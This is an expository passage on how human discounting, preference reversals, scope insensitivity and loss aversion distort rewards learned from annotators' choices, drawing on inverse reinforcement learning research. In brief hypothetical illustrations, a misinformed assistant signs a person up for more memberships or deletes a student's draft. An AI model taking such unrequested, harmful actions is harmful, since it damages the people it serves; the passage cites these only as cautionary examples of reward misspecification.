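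*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how much the assumed discount factor can matter in an application. It estimates rewards from ill workers' choices about whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor, with the reward for working without seeing a doctor set to zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor is 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The same choices give an estimate of 0.46 with a factor of 0.95, and 0.86, clearly above zero, with a factor of 0.99. Whether the workers appear to prefer a day at home therefore depends on how much the analyst assumes they care about the future, and the analyst can't tell from the choices alone which factor is right.

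A learner with the right discount curve for gains may have the wrong one for losses. People discount gains more than losses, and in many of the studies that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately. Suppose annotators give a weight of 0.4 to a benefit 30 days away and 0.8 to a harm at the same delay. A learner that applies 0.4 to both will estimate the harm to be twice as bad as it is.

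People also discount small sums more than large ones. In Thaler's study, participants were indifferent on average between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. Suppose a learner assumes that people value any sum due in a year at 75% of the same sum now, which is right for the $4,000. It would record the $60 as worth only $20, because $15 is 75% of $20. It would therefore overstate how much people value large benefits relative to small ones.

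The wording of a choice also affects how much people discount a delay. In an experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. Developers may therefore get a different learned reward from the same two plans depending on which one they describe as the default.

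*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that if one path is best for an artificial agent in both the short and the long run, every form of discounting leads to the same policy. Likewise, annotators' discounting can mislead a learner only through comparisons that trade something sooner against something later. Developers can remove the delay by asking for feedback after the consequences have arrived.

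A response-level reward model avoids the enormous errors in the table, but it can learn the annotators' inconsistency along with their impatience. A model trained on the judgments of people with k = 0.05 would score 110 in 67 days above 100 in 60 days, but 100 today above 110 in a week. An assistant that used these scores to plan to wait for the 110 would therefore switch to the 100 if it reconsidered after 60 days.

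### Planners who change their minds

Once preferences can reverse, a learner needs to know both a person's discount curve and how the person responds to the reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the possible responses with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1. The person can then exercise, with a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. At either decision they can go home instead, for a reward of 0. They discount a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t).

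Before the person buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is immediate and the benefit is one step away. The rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A resolute planner sticks to the preferences they had at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive planner makes the best plan at each moment and doesn't foresee changing their mind, so they buy the membership but then go home. A sophisticated planner foresees that they won't exercise, so they don't buy the membership.

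The true reward is the same in all three cases, but a learner that assumes consistent planning with no discounting would draw different conclusions from each. Resolute behaviour fits the true reward. If the learner watches the sophisticated planner and already knows the two costs, it will conclude that the benefit of exercise is at most 17, when it is 30. A consistent planner would never pay for a membership and then go home, as the naive planner does. The learner can treat that purchase as noise, or it can conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships, in which case an assistant might sign them up for more.

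Skalse and Abate then ask what a learner could infer from behaviour if it knew the person's discount function and type of planning exactly and had unlimited data. They assume an episodic environment, one that always ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They also allow for mistakes, with better actions more likely than worse ones, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

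With exponential discounting, the three types of planner are identical. With any other discounting, behaviour still shows how much better one action seems than another in the same situation. For naive and sophisticated planners, Skalse and Abate prove that it shows nothing more. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value the person attaches to action a in situation s, including what follows, and Φ(s) is any amount that depends only on the situation. They have not found an equally exact result for resolute planners, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed.

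The remaining ambiguity does harm when a planner discounts differently from the person. Suppose someone gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. They can take 7 now or follow a path, and they usually take the 7. Under one possible reward function, the path yields nothing now and 10 a step later. Under another, it yields 5 now and nothing later. The person would value the path at 5 in both cases, so observing this choice, however often it is repeated, can't distinguish the two functions. But a planner that doesn't discount would follow the path under the first function and take the 7 under the second.

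Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their result covers any true reward function and any episodic environment in which people's actions affect where they end up. Unless the planner discounts the first step exactly as the person does, another reward function explains the person's behaviour equally well but makes the planner behave differently. This holds for all three types of planner. A planner with exponential discounting can avoid this by matching the first step, which for k = 0.05 per day means a factor of 1/1.05, or 0.952. But a hyperbola and an exponential that agree on the first step differ on later ones, and Skalse and Abate also prove that the same ambiguity then returns in at least one environment.

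These theorems show that a wrong answer can fit the data, but not whether a learner would usually choose it, how much worse the resulting plans would be, or whether the learned reward would be too high or too low. They also assume that the learner is right about how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case in the table above, where the learner is wrong about this.

### When an exponential approximation is good enough

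Although the evidence favours hyperbolic discounting, most systems that model people use exponential discounting because it makes planning much easier. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, studied when this does harm. In their setting, an AI system helps a person towards a distant goal by temporarily making them less nearsighted, and it has to decide when an intervention is needed.

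One paper derives a fixed exponential factor that approximates hyperbolic discounting, and proves that an AI system using it never misses a necessary intervention. In the paper's simulations, exponential models of the person also led to better policies than a hyperbolic approximation when the system had to learn as it went along. However, the guarantee doesn't rule out nudging someone who would have acted anyway, which is a minor mistake if the nudge is a phone notification.

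The simplest way to get a one-sided guarantee is to assume too much impatience. For a single delayed benefit, a daily factor of 1/(1 + k) does this. Since (1 + k)^t is never smaller than 1 + kt, the model makes the person at least as impatient as they are at every delay. But the same factor would be a poor choice for inferring rewards. With k = 0.05, a learner would record a benefit of 100 as 173 from comparisons at 30 days, and as about 280 million from comparisons at a year. Moore and colleagues' system is given the goal and only has to predict whether the person will keep working towards it, so an exaggerated discount does little harm. A reward learner has to divide by the discount, so the same exaggeration distorts its estimate of what people value.

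*Delta Matters* (Akagi, 2025) finds that the best intervention for quasi-hyperbolic agents depends critically on δ, the long-run discount factor, which many earlier studies set to 1.

### Three kinds of nearsightedness

Researchers call people who neglect the future "myopic", but people can neglect it in at least three ways. Someone who discounts knows about a future benefit and gives it less weight the further away it is. Someone with a short planning horizon counts everything up to some point in time and nothing after it. Someone who doesn't know the consequences of their actions would give the benefit full weight if they knew about it.

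Simulations usually treat general neglect of the future, a short horizon and hyperbolic discounting as separate biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) models the first by lowering the discount factor γ, and the second by having the simulated person look only h steps ahead, with equal weight on each step. It models hyperbolic discounting by dividing the value of each step by 1 + kV, where V is the value of what comes next. For a single reward r at delay t, this gives r/(1 + ktr), so the simulated person discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones. Real people discount large rewards less steeply, which is a reason for caution in applying results from that model to annotators.

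A short horizon affects a learned reward more abruptly than gradual discounting does. If a person looks 10 steps ahead and the learner assumes no discounting, the learner will value a benefit at step 10 correctly but treat a benefit at step 11 as worthless. Formally, a horizon is a discount function with a weight of 1 up to the limit and 0 beyond it, so Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to it too.

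Different planning biases can produce much the same behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated agents moving around a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. The naive hyperbolic agent set off for the large reward but took the small one when it passed close by. The agent with a short horizon went straight to a nearby reward because the large one was beyond its planning horizon. The sophisticated agent reached the large reward by a longer and more dangerous route that kept it away from the small one. A learner that assumed consistent planning could easily infer from that detour that the agent disliked the small reward.

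Ignorance calls for a different correction, because the person has a false belief about the world. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. If a learner attributed this to hyperbolic discounting instead, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, since a short-term pleasure would explain the late nights. An assistant acting on this reward could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

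## How does insensitivity to magnitude shift a learned reward?

Annotators' judgments of how much an outcome matters may change little with its size, even when its probability and delay are clear. In one survey, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A reward model fitted to such answers as if they were accurate will assign barely more reward to the larger rescue than to the smaller one.

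Unlike distorted probabilities, insensitivity to magnitude is consistent with expected utility, which allows any function from outcomes to values. A learner can therefore fit people's choices perfectly and still infer a different reward from the intended one, whether it scores single outcomes or whole responses.

### The value function

Cumulative prospect theory describes people's response to size with a value function:

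v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

Here x is the change from a reference point, usually the person's current situation. The exponent α sets how quickly value grows with size, and an α below 1 means diminishing sensitivity. The median α among the students Tversky and Kahneman tested was 0.88, at which a prize ten times as large feels 7.6 times as good. The factor λ measures loss aversion, and its median was 2.25.

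Later estimates of loss aversion are somewhat lower. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Two smaller meta-analyses had found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles, and the other estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of brand choice.

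These differences are large enough to change choices. Suppose a person with α = 0.88 could lose $100 on a coin toss. Ignoring probability weighting, they need a possible win of $251 to accept if λ is 2.25, $214 if it is 1.955, and $136 if it is 1.31.

A learner that fits loss-averse choices will record harms as about twice as important, relative to benefits, as they would be without loss aversion. This factor is the same at every probability, so a planner using the learned reward will be about as reluctant as the annotators to accept a harm for the sake of a benefit. The difficulty is that the reference point can move. Suppose a treatment leaves 600 of 1,000 patients alive. Annotators who read that it saves 600 people may see a gain, while those who read that 400 people die may see a loss. The learned value of a death then depends on how developers worded the comparisons. (A training method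 called KTO builds a value function of this kind into its objective on purpose.)

### Diminishing value or scope insensitivity?

An exponent below 1 can reflect a real preference rather than a mistake. A second umbrella is worth less than the first, and a person would still say so after full consideration. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) describes a study of giant panda habitat in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare beyond 200. If the pandas need only a limited amount of land, that answer is sensible, and a reward model should learn it.

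Scope insensitivity is different, because on reflection people would want the quantity to count. Saving people from drowning is a clearer case than protecting habitat, because the thousandth person has as much to lose as the first. The calculations below assume that the intended value of a rescue is proportional to the number of people saved.

Both cases produce the same flat curve, so a learner can't tell them apart from the curve alone. Lopes and Kipperberg list 13 explanations for it from the literature on environmental surveys. Some are ordinary economics, such as diminishing value and tight household budgets. Others are flaws in the survey, such as a vague description or too few respondents. Another is the "warm glow", in which people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which hardly depends on how much good the contribution does. Only the economic effects belong in the intended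 reward, and even among these, a tight budget reflects how much money the respondent has rather than how much they value the birds.

### What surveys have found

Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The bird survey is the best-known example. Exxon hired a research group after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 because it expected a court case in which such surveys might set the damages. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in two malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that kill migrating waterfowl. Each shopper read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The team kept 855 responses after removing protest answers and outliers.

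| Birds saved | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

If value grows as n^a, where n is the quantity, the exponent a measures how much people respond to quantity. An exponent of 1 means value is proportional to quantity, and 0 means quantity makes no difference. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean offer by 10%, which gives an exponent of 0.02.

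In a 1992 telephone survey, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked one group what they would pay for better environmental services, a second group for better disaster preparedness, and a third for rescue equipment and personnel alone. The researchers treated each good as part of the one before it. The mean offers were $136, $152 and $123. When people in the first group divided up their $136, they assigned only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction.

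Hsee and Rottenstreich's *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) offers a psychological explanation. In their experiments, people who valued something by calculation responded fairly steadily to its quantity, while people who valued it by feeling distinguished between none and some but were largely insensitive to further increases. Value by feeling is then close to a step function, with an exponent near 0 for every quantity above zero.

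The economist Richard Carson disputes the general claim in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and the groups asked about larger amounts were willing to pay significantly more. In 19 of these studies, people were largely valuing things they don't use, such as distant wetlands, for which critics had expected no such difference.

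Carson also objects to the famous examples. People asked about environmental services had little reason to think they included disaster preparedness. The bird survey also described its three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a respondent who cared about the population as a whole had some reason to treat them alike. After trimming the most extreme answers, Carson finds that offers rose significantly with the share of birds saved. But they still don't rise at every step, and Carson concedes that the survey probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

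Meta-analyses mostly support Carson's view that people respond to scope to some degree. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, pooled studies of visibility in national parks, and Carson reports that the values people gave rose systematically with the size of the improvement. A 2011 meta-analysis by Elena Ojea and Maria Loureiro, which Lopes and Kipperberg cite, suggests that people respond more when a survey states the change as an absolute quantity.

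Whether a study passes such a test can depend on the statistical method, though. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, re-ran 52 comparisons between groups, nine of them about scope. Across all 52, the share with a significant difference in the expected direction ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on how they estimated willingness to pay.

A statistically significant response to magnitude is not enough for a reward model, because planning depends on how much better the larger outcome is. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, make the same criticism of the surveys, and found only three studies that let them judge whether the response was large enough. One of the teams they criticised replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that Desvousges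 and colleagues had misread its study.

Some published figures allow a rough calculation of the exponent. In data that Carson reanalysed, people offered $79 to protect 57 wilderness areas and $29 to protect one that contained about a tenth of the land, which gives an exponent of 0.44. Another team gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who reasoned aloud. Without the two largest answers, the mean offers were $54, $62 and $88, which gives an exponent of 0.11. In Lopes and Kipperberg's survey of Norwegians, the average household would pay 1,086 kroner a year to prevent a small oil spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, which implies an exponent of no more than about 0.14.

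These four cases are not a representative sample, and limited budgets push exponents down in payment surveys. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to be proportional, and few people can spare that much. Annotators who compare plans spend nothing, so they may respond more to quantity.

Another reason is that people may doubt the larger promise. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for how likely respondents thought each spill was, their measure of responsiveness rose from 0.27 to 0.41. An annotator who gives little extra credit to a plan that promises to save a million people may likewise have reasonable doubts that it will. A learner that assumes the plan will save a million people would wrongly infer that the annotator cares little about the additional lives.

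Carson blames the remaining failures on small samples, poor descriptions and quick formats that don't encourage people to pay attention. That is a good defence of careful surveys, but it offers little reassurance about reward models, because annotators working through long queues of answers are more like shoppers filling in a form than people sitting through an in-person interview with maps and photographs.

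### What a policy does with a compressed reward

Suppose annotators value the rescue of n people at n^0.2. The exponent is an illustration, but it lies well inside the range from the surveys. The learner records the same values. Now compare two plans:

- A sure rescue of 100 people scores 100^0.2 = 2.51.
- A 50% chance of rescuing 1,000 people scores 0.5 × 1,000^0.2 = 0.5 × 3.98 = 1.99.

A policy that maximises the learned reward chooses to save 100 people for certain over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, although the riskier plan saves five times as many on average. The learned reward for saving 1,000 people is only 1.6 times the reward for saving 100, so the policy would need a 63% chance of success before it switched. Under the intended reward, it would switch at 10%. The policy looks cautious only because the learned reward undervalues the larger rescue, as the probabilities were judged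 correctly.

The same curve can make a policy favor several small rescues over one large one, even when the large one saves more people. A planner that adds up the rewards of separate outcomes gives ten rescues of ten people each a total of 10 × 10^0.2 = 15.8, against 3.98 for one rescue of 1,000, so it chooses to save 100 people instead of 1,000. Even four rescues of one person each score 4.00, slightly more than the rescue of 1,000. This happens because each rescue starts at the steep beginning of the curve, where the first person saved adds a full point.

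The size of both errors depends on the exponent.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Chance of saving 1,000 that matches a sure 100 | Single rescues that outscore one rescue of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional value | 1 | 10% | 1,001 |
| Money, Tversky and Kahneman | 0.88 | 13% | 437 |
| Wilderness areas, Carson's reanalysis | 0.44 | 36% | 21 |
| Illustration | 0.2 | 63% | 4 |
| Birds, thinking aloud | 0.11 | 78% | 3 |
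| Birds, shopping malls | 0.02 | 95% | 2 |

The curvature that economists measure for money would do little harm to a learned reward, but even the highest exponent from environmental surveys would do a great deal.

A response-level reward model shows the first error, like an outcome-level one, if annotators judge a risky plan by multiplying its chance of success by how valuable success feels. The second error occurs only when scores are added together. An annotator who reads one plan containing ten small rescues may think of it as saving 100 people. But training raises the average score over many prompts, so a model with limited capacity gains more from giving many people slightly useful answers than from giving one enormously useful answer.

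Some learners can't represent the curve. The robot learner that Tung and colleagues tested, for example, gives each feature a fixed weight, so two collisions count twice as much as one. Such a learner would give every person saved the same value, so it would choose correctly between the sure rescue and the gamble. Its error would instead be in the value of saving a person relative to other goods. If all its comparisons involve rescues of ten people, it learns a value of 10^0.2/10 = 0.158 per person. If they involve rescues of 1,000, it learns 0.004. The amount of money or time the planner will spend to save one person therefore differs by a factor of 40, depending on the size of the rescues that annotators happened to see.

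Even a learner that knew the exact curve could badly misjudge the quantity. To recover the quantity from a felt value of n^0.2, it has to raise that value to the fifth power, which turns a 10% error in the felt value into a 61% error in the quantity. Simulations in *Human irrationality* also suggest that knowing the bias has limited value. They model loss aversion and scope insensitivity together by replacing each reward r with log(1 + |r|), multiplied by a negative constant for losses. Although the learner knew exactly how the simulated person was biased, this bias never made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, while every other kind of bias did at some strength. This is probably because the logarithm compresses differences between large rewards, so large and very large rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour.

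### What side-by-side comparisons change

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons between pairs, which make quantity much easier to judge. If two plans differ only in how many people they save, almost anyone will choose the larger number. If saving n people has a value of n^0.2, a rescue of 1,000 scores 1.47 more than a rescue of 100, and the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts that 81% of people will choose it. This difference in value is too small, but the order is right, so a policy that only has to choose between these two plans will choose correctly. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* reports consistent experimental evidence that judgments by feeling work more like a ranking than a measurement, which helps explain why they respond so little to scope.

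In practice the gap may not even shrink. Suppose 99 people in 100 choose to save 1,000 people rather than 100, and 99 in 100 also choose to save 101 rather than 100, because the better option is obvious in both cases. Fitted separately, the two comparisons give the same difference in reward, 4.6 points. This happens because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how consistently people choose, and people can choose consistently even when the difference is trivial.

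An answer offering a smaller quantity can score higher when the answers also differ in another feature. Suppose one answer describes a plan to help 1,000 people in plain prose, and another describes a plan to help 100 people and opens with a moving story about one of them. If the story is worth 2 points to annotators, the second answer scores 4.51 and the first 3.98, so 63% of annotators choose the second. The plain plan would have to help about 1,870 people to score the same. If value were proportional to quantity, with 100 people still worth 2.51, the plain plan would be worth 25.1 and the story would make no practical difference. Compression therefore gives more influence to every feature that annotators don't compress, including length, tone and formatting.

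How much people compress magnitudes depends on whether they see the options together. Christopher Hsee showed this in the 1990s with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller one offered more. Psychologists call the first condition joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation. Hsee argued that the number of entries means little to someone with nothing to compare it with, whereas a torn cover is plainly bad.

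Scope surveys show a similar contrast. Carson reports that when the same person values several amounts of a good, they almost always offer more money for larger amounts. Critics answer that such people are only trying to look consistent and would give a bigger number to anything that sounds bigger. Carson counters with a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California, where people were evidently reading the descriptions and not just following the numbers. They valued the first two rises highly but the third much less, because it would topple many of the lake's mineral towers.

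In the surveys that found little response to scope, each group saw only one amount, which is separate evaluation. Annotators who rate one answer at a time also evaluate separately, while those who compare two answers evaluate them jointly. Ratings of single answers should therefore compress magnitude more than side-by-side comparisons do, and rewards fitted to them should show the errors in the table above more strongly. A rating scale that stops at 7 compresses magnitude further, because an annotator who gives a 6 to a plan that saves 100 people can give only one more point to a plan that saves a million. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) notes that people's ratings become more linear under joint evaluation, and finds the same in language models' ratings of gains and losses.

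Pairs give this protection only for quantities that both answers state. If one answer says that a policy would prevent 40,000 deaths and the other says that it would "save many lives", the annotator again has a number and nothing to compare it with. Developers also usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, so nobody compares a plan for 100 people under one prompt with a plan for 100,000 under another. The reward model has to place the two plans on a common scale without direct evidence of how far apart they should be.

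## How much damage does a wrong model of human choice do?

In the calculations so far, learners that misjudged how people choose got some rewards wrong by a tenth and others by a factor of thousands. Each calculation held the other rewards fixed at their correct values. Real learners have to infer many rewards at once, so researchers have asked how the error in a learned reward grows with the error in the assumed model of human choice. Their answers range from growth in proportion to growth without limit, partly because some study typical errors and others study the worst case. Most of this work is on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

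### When a small mistake stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two results about how errors in the human model affect the learned reward, one alarming and one reassuring. They measured the human model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts a person's choices exactly and grows as its predictions get worse. They measured the reward error by the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters.

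In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model of human choice can make the learned reward badly wrong. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model's predictions, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes which end of the range they prefer. Suppose θ is close to 0, but the person hugely overvalues numbers very close to 1. This region is so narrow that they almost never choose a number in it, so the learner's assumed model, which leaves out the overvaluation, predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the learner sees only one choice, and that choice is exactly 1, it concludes that θ is close to 1, which is about as wrong as it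 could be.

This construction places the flaw at exactly the action the learner happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The distortions that economists have measured, such as overweighting small probabilities, occur whether or not a learner is observing.

The reassuring result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition:

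expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c measures how sharply people's choices depend on the reward. When the mistakes in the predicted choices are small, KL divergence grows roughly with their square, so halving them also halves the limit on the reward error. The condition can fail in simple tasks, though. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best step if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between.

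The bound is looser when c is smaller. The theorem applies to the harms discussed earlier, because a comparison is a choice between two actions and the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the condition as long as rewards stay within a limited range. If a learner estimates the size of a harm from comparisons in which the harm has probability p, then c is at most p²/4. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 32 when the probability is 50% and at least 80,000 when it is 1%, so the theorem does not rule out a fourfold exaggeration of a rare harm.

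The team also derived limits for two particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the KL divergence is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives a limit of 500. A model that uses no information about the person and gives all five actions equal probability has a divergence of at most 1.6, so the formula guarantees almost nothing for patient planners. The limit for people with wrong beliefs about what their actions do has the same weakness.

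In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than these limits allow. Simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The learner assumed neither bias and inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour. Its error grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

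Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate them, then changed the learner's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play to this imitation. As the model became more accurate, the learner's estimate of the pad's location improved, with no sign of a sudden failure. But the learner had to infer only one number, as in the grid experiment, which limited how wrong it could be.

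### A biased person read as a rational one

The simulations in *Human irrationality* gave the learner more to infer, and the results were worse. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s as the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r + γV(s′))

The sum runs over the situations s′ that action a might lead to, each with its probability, immediate reward r and discounted future value. Each simulated bias changes one part of the equation.

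| Part changed | What the simulated person does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Picks better actions more often, but not always | Random error |
| P | Raises each probability to a power n, then rescales | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| P | Shifts probability towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Compresses large rewards and magnifies losses | "Prospect bias" |
| r + γV | Counts the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
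| γ | Discounts more steeply, stops at a horizon, or discounts hyperbolically | Nearsightedness |

The team generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. With so few candidates it could do this exactly, so its errors don't come from approximation. Its score was the log loss, or −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16.

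A learner that treated biased people as noisily rational did far worse than one that knew their bias, and in some cases worse than one that ignored the data and kept its initial probabilities. This can happen because a learner with the wrong model still becomes confident. If it ends up giving the true reward function a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9. However, log loss doesn't measure how bad the resulting plans would be, because a learner that is sure of a nearly correct reward function scores as badly as one that is equally sure of an absurd one.

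When the learner knew the bias exactly, though, every bias except prospect bias could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. In one driving simulation, for example, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, and the learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner can infer almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if it matters a lot. A learner that knows the driver plans three steps ahead can tell these cases apart, and its log loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. With the seven-step driver, it falls only to 1.38.

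The same driver misleads a learner that assumes farsighted planning. None of the four weights would make a farsighted driver leave the road, so the learner has to treat the manoeuvre as a mistake or, if it can adjust the other rewards, infer that the driver doesn't mind being off the road. The team confirmed that the wrong model greatly harmed inference in this environment too.

"Perfectly rational" here means never making a mistake, and someone who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more about their preferences. If one option is worth θ and another is worth nothing, a perfect chooser who always takes the first reveals only that θ is positive. Someone who sometimes errs makes fewer mistakes as θ grows, so θ can be estimated from their error rate. Random error alone was among the most informative of the simulated biases.

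The exception for prospect bias doesn't cover people who overweight rare events, because this bias changes only the values of outcomes, not their probabilities. The bias that raises probabilities to a power n is a better guide to such people when n is below 1. Because each action in the random environments had two possible results, this bias follows the same odds formula as Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, with n as the sensitivity to probability and δ equal to 1. The most informative setting was n = 0.1, and only a strong optimism bias was more informative. At n = 0.1 a 1% chance counts as 39%, whereas at the average human sensitivity of 0.68 it counts as about 4%, so the simulated people at this setting distorted probabilities far more than real people do.

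In many cases, the learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, was also better than ignoring nearsightedness. If this holds for annotators, a rough estimate of their probability weighting could be worth using, even though published estimates vary so much.

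### What a learner cannot guarantee

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which mistakes about human behaviour are harmless with unlimited data. A learner that assumes noisy rationality is sure to find a reward with the correct best policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others. Hurried or careless people can meet this condition, but it fails for people who usually take a sure $100 over a better gamble.

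The learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, only if the person's choices fit the noisily rational formula for some value of the rationality parameter β. Assuming the wrong β does no harm, since it only rescales the reward.

A wrong discount factor, or wrong transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each possible result), removes even the guarantee about the best policies. That theorem requires an exact match, however, and the 2023 paper suggests that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the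 discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, even slightly, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one.

Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.95 per step and a planner uses 0.96. Any reward function that fits the person's behaviour will still fit it if we add 95 to the reward for entering some state and subtract 100 from the reward for whatever they do next, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. But for the planner, entering that state is now worth 1 less, because 95 − 0.96 × 100 = −1. If we multiply both amounts by a thousand, the person's choices still don't change, but the planner's loss grows to 1,000, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

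Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem, and they are the case in the theorems closest to probability weighting. Suppose a risky action has a 1% chance of an accident, but the person acts as if it were 5%. If we take any reward function that fits their behaviour and make the accident 1,900 points worse and the accident-free result 100 points better, it still fits, because 5% of 1,900 and 95% of 100 are both 95. But a planner that uses the true 1% now values the risky action 80 points more highly, because the changes add 99 points and subtract 19. The opposite changes would make it value the action 80 points less. The person's behaviour fits all of these reward functions equally well, including ones that make the planner too reckless or too timid.

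The factor w(p)/p gave a definite direction for the error only because the calculation held the value of the safe result fixed. A learner will predictably exaggerate a rare harm if it has separate information about the value of safe results, such as comparisons between riskless options. Without that information, the direction of the error depends on the learner's starting assumptions.

When an action has two possible results and everyone agrees which is worse, a person who gives a 1% risk a weight of 5% behaves exactly like a person who believes the risk is 5%. In more complicated cases, the two can behave differently. Under cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank and on whether it is a gain or a loss, so the weights change with the reward, while a wrong belief about an action's results does not. The theorem about transition probabilities therefore doesn't cover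 every form of probability weighting, although the 2023 result about the noisily rational formula does.

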